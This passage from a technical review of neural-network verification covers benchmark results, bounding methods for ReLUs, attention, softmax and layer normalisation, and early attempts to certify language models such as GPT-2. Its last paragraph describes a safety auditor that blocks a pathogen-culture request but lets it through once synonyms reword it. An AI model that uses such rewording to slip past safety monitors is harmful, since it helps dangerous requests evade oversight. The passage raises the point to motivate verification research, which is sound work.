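n2v found nearly as many counterexamples as the best tools and proved nothing. To find a counterexample, a tool only has to run the network and follow its gradient, so a complete set of layers is enough. A proof needs bounds that survive eight blocks of accumulated error.

SuperSimple also proved nothing, but for a different reason in at least some cases. Its bounds may have been tight enough for some of these instances but too slow to compute. It uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, which proved several TinyImageNet properties in under a second, probably without much splitting. But SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Its eight proofs on the smaller YOLO network took between 116 and 137 seconds, and the time limit for the residual classifiers is only 100 seconds. The filter that removed images provable by a basic method also put SuperSimple at a disadvantage.

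NNV, by contrast, proved more properties than PyRAT on both benchmarks but found only a third as many counterexamples in total. Its developers say that it searches by simulating a fixed number of samples, while n2v, from the same university, uses a gradient-based attack. When a network has thousands of inputs, random samples rarely hit a small violating region. Some of NNV's proofs may also carry only probabilistic guarantees, because its developers have a statistical method for larger networks and do not say on which benchmarks they used it.

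Even the best tools left 40 CIFAR-100 and 22 TinyImageNet instances unsettled. Ferrari and colleagues explain why splitting works less well on larger networks: with many unstable ReLUs, fixing one of them changes the bounds very little. They therefore tighten the bounds before splitting, using constraints that cover several ReLUs together. For example, let p and q each lie between −1 and 1, and let

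r = ReLU(p + q) and s = ReLU(p − q).

Separate triangles allow r + s to reach p + 2, which can be as high as 3, but the true sum never exceeds p + 1, which is at most 2. A single joint constraint, r + s ≤ p + 1, removes the excess without splitting. With such constraints, Ferrari and colleagues increased the share of images that were both correctly classified and proved robust by up to 28% on difficult networks. α,β-CROWN adds constraints called cutting planes for the same purpose.

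TinyImageNet has three times as many inputs as CIFAR-100 and about as many parameters as the larger CIFAR-100 network, yet the two leading tools settled a larger share of its instances, while PyRAT and NNV settled a smaller share. Difficulty also depends on how the network was trained, how large the perturbation is and which images were selected, so comparing these two benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of input size.

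### VGG-16: a large network with small input sets

The VGG-16 benchmark provides a cleaner comparison because all 18 instances use the same network. Stanley Bak proposed it to test verifiers on a larger scale, with a well-known classifier for 224 by 224 pixel photographs. Some properties let a single pixel change and others let every pixel change. A script picked the pixels at random, so the properties test scale and do not come from an application.

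The final step of bound propagation shows how the number of changing inputs enters the result. After the backward pass, the verifier has a linear expression a·x + c that lies below the output. If each input can move by at most ε from its original value x̂ᵢ, the lowest value of that expression is

a·x̂ + c − ε Σ |aᵢ|,

where the sum covers only the inputs that can change. Suppose that every coefficient is 0.001 in size and ε is 1/255. A single colour pixel, with three values, lowers the limit by about 0.00001. All 150,528 values together lower it by 0.59, which may be enough to change the label. The 138 million parameters do not appear in the formula directly, although they determine the coefficients.

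A small change also leaves most of the network fixed. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, 3.2 million of them in the first layer. Its filters cover three by three pixels and produce 64 values at each position, so one pixel can affect only 576 ReLUs in the first layer and 1,600 in the second. The other ReLUs in those layers stay constant, as does the output of every pooling window that receives only constants. The affected region grows with each layer until it covers most of the image, but the verifier starts with very little uncertainty.

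The running times fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 27 seconds on each of the first 15 instances, and about 9 seconds on most of them, which is probably the time needed to process the network once. The last three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200 seconds. Vibecheck proved one of these three, in 1,059 seconds, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. The competition report does not list the number of pixels for each instance, but the last three presumably allow the widest changes.

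A result on a 138-million-parameter network therefore means little unless we know how much of the input could vary. Geng and colleagues could not prove their much broader activation patterns on VGG-19, a slightly deeper network of the same family.

### Object detectors

A classifier gives one label for a whole picture, but a car or an aircraft usually needs a system that identifies the objects in view and locates them. Object detectors do this, and many safety-critical systems depend on them. Three competition benchmarks use detectors, and each either makes verification manageable in a different way or avoids the need for proofs.

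The YOLO benchmark uses a version of the object detector YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. The output keeps its full size, with five proposed boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 boxes in total. Each box has a position, a confidence score and scores for the possible classes. The input images have 1/64 the area of the 416 by 416 pixel images that YOLOv2 commonly uses.

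The property requires that, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the original object with a confidence above a set threshold. Writing "box j succeeds" for this condition on a single box, it has the form

for all x in the allowed set, box 1 succeeds or box 2 succeeds or … or box 845 succeeds.

A counterexample must make all the boxes fail at once. As a shortcut, a verifier can look for one box that succeeds on the entire allowed set. Finding one proves the property, but the property can also hold without such a box. The property permits extra false detections, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every cell could satisfy it for a picture of a pedestrian. It also covers only the network's raw output, not the later step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes.

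α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, most of them in about two seconds. It failed on the other six despite an average limit of five minutes, so more time would probably help less than tighter bounds. NeuralSAT needed about three seconds for most of its 64 proofs. The network's developers had trained it adversarially and kept its weights small, both of which tend to make bounds tighter. As with NN4Sys, nobody found a violation in this benchmark or in VGG-16, so neither tests soundness.

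CCTSDB is named after a data set of Chinese traffic signs. Its networks contain residual connections, max pooling and a clipping operation that limits values to a fixed range. Four tools settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28. Only two inputs vary, so splitting the input range works well, as it does with the aircraft networks. The benchmark is therefore a good check that a tool reads the layers correctly, but a weak test of whether it can handle changes to a whole image.

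The Collins detector has 1.8 million parameters, fewer than the residual classifiers, but its input has 1.2 million values, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. If each input value had the coefficient of 0.001 from the VGG-16 example, changing all the values by 1/255 would lower the limit by 4.7. All six properties were violated. Four tools found a counterexample to each, and NNV found two, again fewer than n2v.

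Because no instance required a proof, a perfect score on this benchmark shows that a tool can run the detector and attack it, but not that it can bound leaky ReLUs, max pooling and squares over 1.2 million inputs. Collins could test for this second ability by adding properties in which only a small patch of the image changes, as in the easier VGG-16 instances, and then enlarging the patch until the tools fail. If the patch represented something specific, such as a water drop on the lens, the property would also relate more clearly to the aircraft.

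## Vision transformers and language models

Transformers can process both images and text. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, a language model cuts text into words and parts of words, and both represent each piece, or token, as a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates each token using information from the others. This involves multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

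### What attention computes

For each token i, an attention layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are all linear functions of the token. It then calculates

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ)/Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ), oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of a query. The score aᵢⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights sᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output oᵢ is the weighted average of the values. A layer usually has several "heads" that do this in parallel with different weights. If the input can vary, so can everything in these formulas.

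**Products.** Suppose one number in a query is q = 2 + x and the matching number in a key is k = 2 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product is 4 − x², which lies between 3 and 4. Both factors lie between 1 and 3, so interval bounds put the product between 1 and 9. The standard linear bounds, which carry the name of the engineer Garth McCormick, are

qk ≥ l_q k + l_k q − l_q l_k,
qk ≥ u_q k + u_k q − u_q u_k,
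qk ≤ u_q k + l_k q − u_q l_k,
qk ≤ l_q k + u_k q − l_q u_k,

where l and u are the lower and upper limits of each factor. The first one holds because q − l_q and k − l_k are never negative, so their product isn't either. In the example it gives k + q − 1 = 3, the exact minimum. The two upper bounds are 5 − 2x and 5 + 2x, and their average is 5. The verifier therefore gets a range of 3 to 5, which is much better than 1 to 9 but still too wide. The error of these bounds can reach a quarter of the two ranges multiplied together, here 2 × 2/4 = 1. If both ranges double, the possible error quadruples, so it grows quickly from layer to layer.

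If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, softmax gives the first token a weight between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction separately gets an upper limit of 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. It also loses information if it doesn't use the fact that the weights add up to 1. For example, if three weights lie in [0.45, 0.7], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], the second can be at most 0.35, because the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.2. The second weight is therefore always smaller than the first, but the ranges taken separately allow it to be larger.

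In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the condition that softmax weights sum to one throughout the calculation. When they only need to know which token gets the largest weight, they compare the scores directly, because softmax preserves their order. Other verifiers use zonotopes, sets that record how several values depend on shared variables. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) say that plain zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely, and that a more expressive kind needed mixed integer programming, whose running time can grow exponentially.

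**Layer normalisation.** Most transformers rescale each token using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own numbers:

yₖ = γₖ(xₖ − μ)/σ + βₖ.

The formula resembles batch normalisation, except that μ and σ change with the input instead of being fixed after training, so the verifier has to divide by an uncertain number. If σ can range from 0.5 to 2, the same numerator can give results that differ by a factor of four. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that, before the final rescaling by γ and β, the squares of a token's n numbers add up to n, apart from a tiny constant. None of the numbers can therefore be larger than √(n − 1). This caps the bounds, but for GPT-2, with 768 numbers per token, the cap is 27.7, which is too loose to prove much by itself.

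### Choosing where to split

A verifier splits a ReLU at zero because the function is linear on either side. An exponential or a product has no such point. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed a method called GenBaB that chooses one, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN. If a function's input lies between l and u, GenBaB looks for the split point p that minimises

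∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dx,

the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of p.

Splitting a range away from its midpoint can give tighter bounds, as the exponential function shows for x between 0 and 4. If the upper bound is the straight line between the endpoints and the lower bound is the tangent at the midpoint, the area between them is about 82. Splitting at x = 2 reduces it to 25, while splitting at 2.6 reduces it to 19, because the exponential bends more sharply on the right. GenBaB calculates good split points for many ranges in advance and stores them in a table, then looks up the closest entry during verification.

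For a product, the verifier can split either factor. In the example above, splitting q at 2 separates negative from positive x. When x is negative, q lies between 1 and 2 and k between 2 and 3, and the third McCormick bound becomes 2k + 2q − 4 = 4, the exact maximum. The case of positive x is symmetrical. A number in a transformer often feeds more than one product, so splitting it can tighten several operations. GenBaB therefore adds up the areas for all of those operations.

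The verifier must also decide which numbers to split. GenBaB reuses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much splitting each one would help. On a network with four layers of 100 sine functions, it raised the share of proved properties from 4% to 60%.

### The ViT benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's ViT benchmark to encourage work on transformers. Its two networks sort small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and epsilon is 1/255.

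| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | adversarial, epsilon 2/255 | adversarial with a small term for interval bounds, epsilon 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

To make these networks verifiable, the team reduced the number of layers and heads and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which removes the uncertain division. The networks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Softmax and the products remain, so the benchmark does test attention, but on a small scale. With four patches, a head compares only 16 pairs. The networks' accuracy is also low compared with the 84% that one of Kaulen's convolutional networks reached on the same data set.

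In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT answered "holds" for all 200, but those answers remain doubtful because the properties have no known answers to check them against, unlike the attention instances that Troxell and colleagues constructed. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of instances on residual networks with more than 30 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. The two benchmarks use different images and filtering, so attention may not explain all of the difference in results.

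Larger transformers can be easier to verify if few inputs vary. The networks in the cGAN benchmark generate road images from a distance and four other numbers. They have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some include vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances.

### Attempts on language models

Verification of language networks began with smaller recurrent models. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes POPQORN, which uses planes to bound the products inside such models, and DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues later designed for transformers. The safeNLP benchmark verifies only a small classifier that receives a language model's embeddings.

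Zhang and colleagues worked with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. They let every number in the token embeddings change by up to a small epsilon. One property they tried to verify requires an attention head to keep giving the most weight to the same token. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head attended to the expected token every time and the other did so 36 times. With an epsilon of 0.0005, they could prove this property for the first head on all 60 sentences but for the second on only one.

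Those first-layer results are proofs. For the whole model, Zhang and colleagues approximate the stack of layers with a linear function around the original input and add an allowance for the error. They estimate this error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. Samples can miss the worst error, so the whole-model results are not strict proofs, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound. They also derive an error bound that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. An attack on 150 examples at three values of epsilon found no counterexample to the certificates.

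The input sets are also very small. An epsilon of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the set contains no text except the original. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per example. Random samples and attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from real rewordings. They verify stand-ins, simpler networks that researchers train to imitate part of a language model using features that people can label. If M is a layer of the model and R its stand-in, the property is

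for all h in a given set, every entry of M(h) − R(h) lies between −δ and δ.

For each word, Ladner and Althoff take the region spanned by the embeddings of its synonyms. Verifiers can't yet propagate such a region through a full model, so at later layers they use regions built around sampled rewordings. The proof covers each layer's region, but some rewordings may fall outside it. They verified stand-ins for layers of GPT-2 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. GPT-2's stand-ins became less faithful in later layers. Retraining one of them with the verifier's bounds reduced the proven upper bound on its error by about 90%.

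*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) concerns a narrower task, closing quotation marks correctly, in a model the size of GPT-2. A solver checked this behaviour on a specified set of prompts and a limited choice of next tokens. It verified a specially constructed component, not GPT-2's original mechanism, and a counterexample exists outside the specified prompts.

| Work | Model | What it certifies | Inputs |
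|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 and 355 million parameters | attention patterns and, with a sampled error estimate, outputs | tiny changes to embeddings |
| Ladner and Althoff | single layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | a stand-in stays close to the layer | regions around sampled synonym rewordings |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | constructed component at GPT-2 scale | correct closing of quotation marks | declared prompts |

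Memory is another obstacle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard bound propagation must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single processor. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data across several processors. More memory allows larger models but does not make the bounds tighter. The developers of NeuralSAT are instead working on how sets are represented, and in 2026 they proposed ZonoGPT, which is meant for large GPT models.

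### Limits in theory

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a lower limit on the work of a black-box verifier, which can submit texts to a model but can't read its weights. In the worst case, the verifier has to try every text of up to n tokens. If it skips even one, the model might violate the specification on that text, so a sound verifier can't report "holds". GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

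This argument does not apply to verifiers that read the weights, because they can bound many inputs at once. But the problem is still hard for them in the worst case. Transformers with ReLUs, no normalisation and attention outputs set to zero include the simple one-hidden-layer networks for which Sälzer and Lange proved verification NP-hard, at least if the embeddings can vary continuously.

If a model accepts texts only up to a fixed length and runs in finite precision, any yes-or-no property of its individual answers is decidable in principle, because a program could test every text. That argument fails if text length is unlimited. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends restricting verification to sets of texts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a given pattern, so a verifier can reason about the pattern instead of listing the texts.

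### What to require of a language model

Someone still has to choose the property to verify. A natural candidate is that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the model's next word, but Ladner and Althoff found that a single replacement changed the prediction in 21% of cases. Sometimes the prediction should change, since a good model completes "New York is the Big" with "Apple" but should not complete "New York is the Large" that way.

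Other proposals make the requirement more specific. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) develops formal certificates of fairness. A fairness property could require a model that screens job applications to give the same answer when "he" is changed to "she". *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses a logic for probabilities over a limited number of steps. Such a logic can express the requirement that a banned word has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing within the next 20 tokens. This accounts for the way a language model chooses each token based on those it has already written. But GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens, so a practical check has to leave out most of them.

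Ladner and Althoff are optimistic that formal guarantees can eventually cover a whole model. They propose to verify each block separately, by proving that

if h is in Hₖ₋₁, then Fₖ(h) is in Hₖ,

where Fₖ is block k and the sets H are boxes. If every link in this chain holds, any input in the first box ends up in the last one, and no verifier ever has to analyse the whole model at once. At present the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer. Ladner and Althoff suggest enlarging them, computing tighter bounds or retraining the blocks that fail.

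Retraining may be the most promising of these, since it has worked for image classifiers, but it could make the model less capable. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* objects to one common approach, which limits how fast a model's output can change with its input. Such limits get looser with every layer, and they prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, which tasks with exact rules require. Even if retraining succeeds, the chain proves only what its author can express as conditions on numbers. Nobody can express "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" that way, for the same reason that nobody can define which pictures show a dog.

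A monitor may be easier to specify than the model it watches. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a safety auditor refuses a request because a stand-in's features indicate the culture of a pathogen. When the request is reworded with synonyms, the features indicate workplace culture, and the auditor allows it. A useful specification would require the warning features to stay active under every rewording in a given set. But even with the retrained stand-in, Ladner and Althoff could prove this for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.
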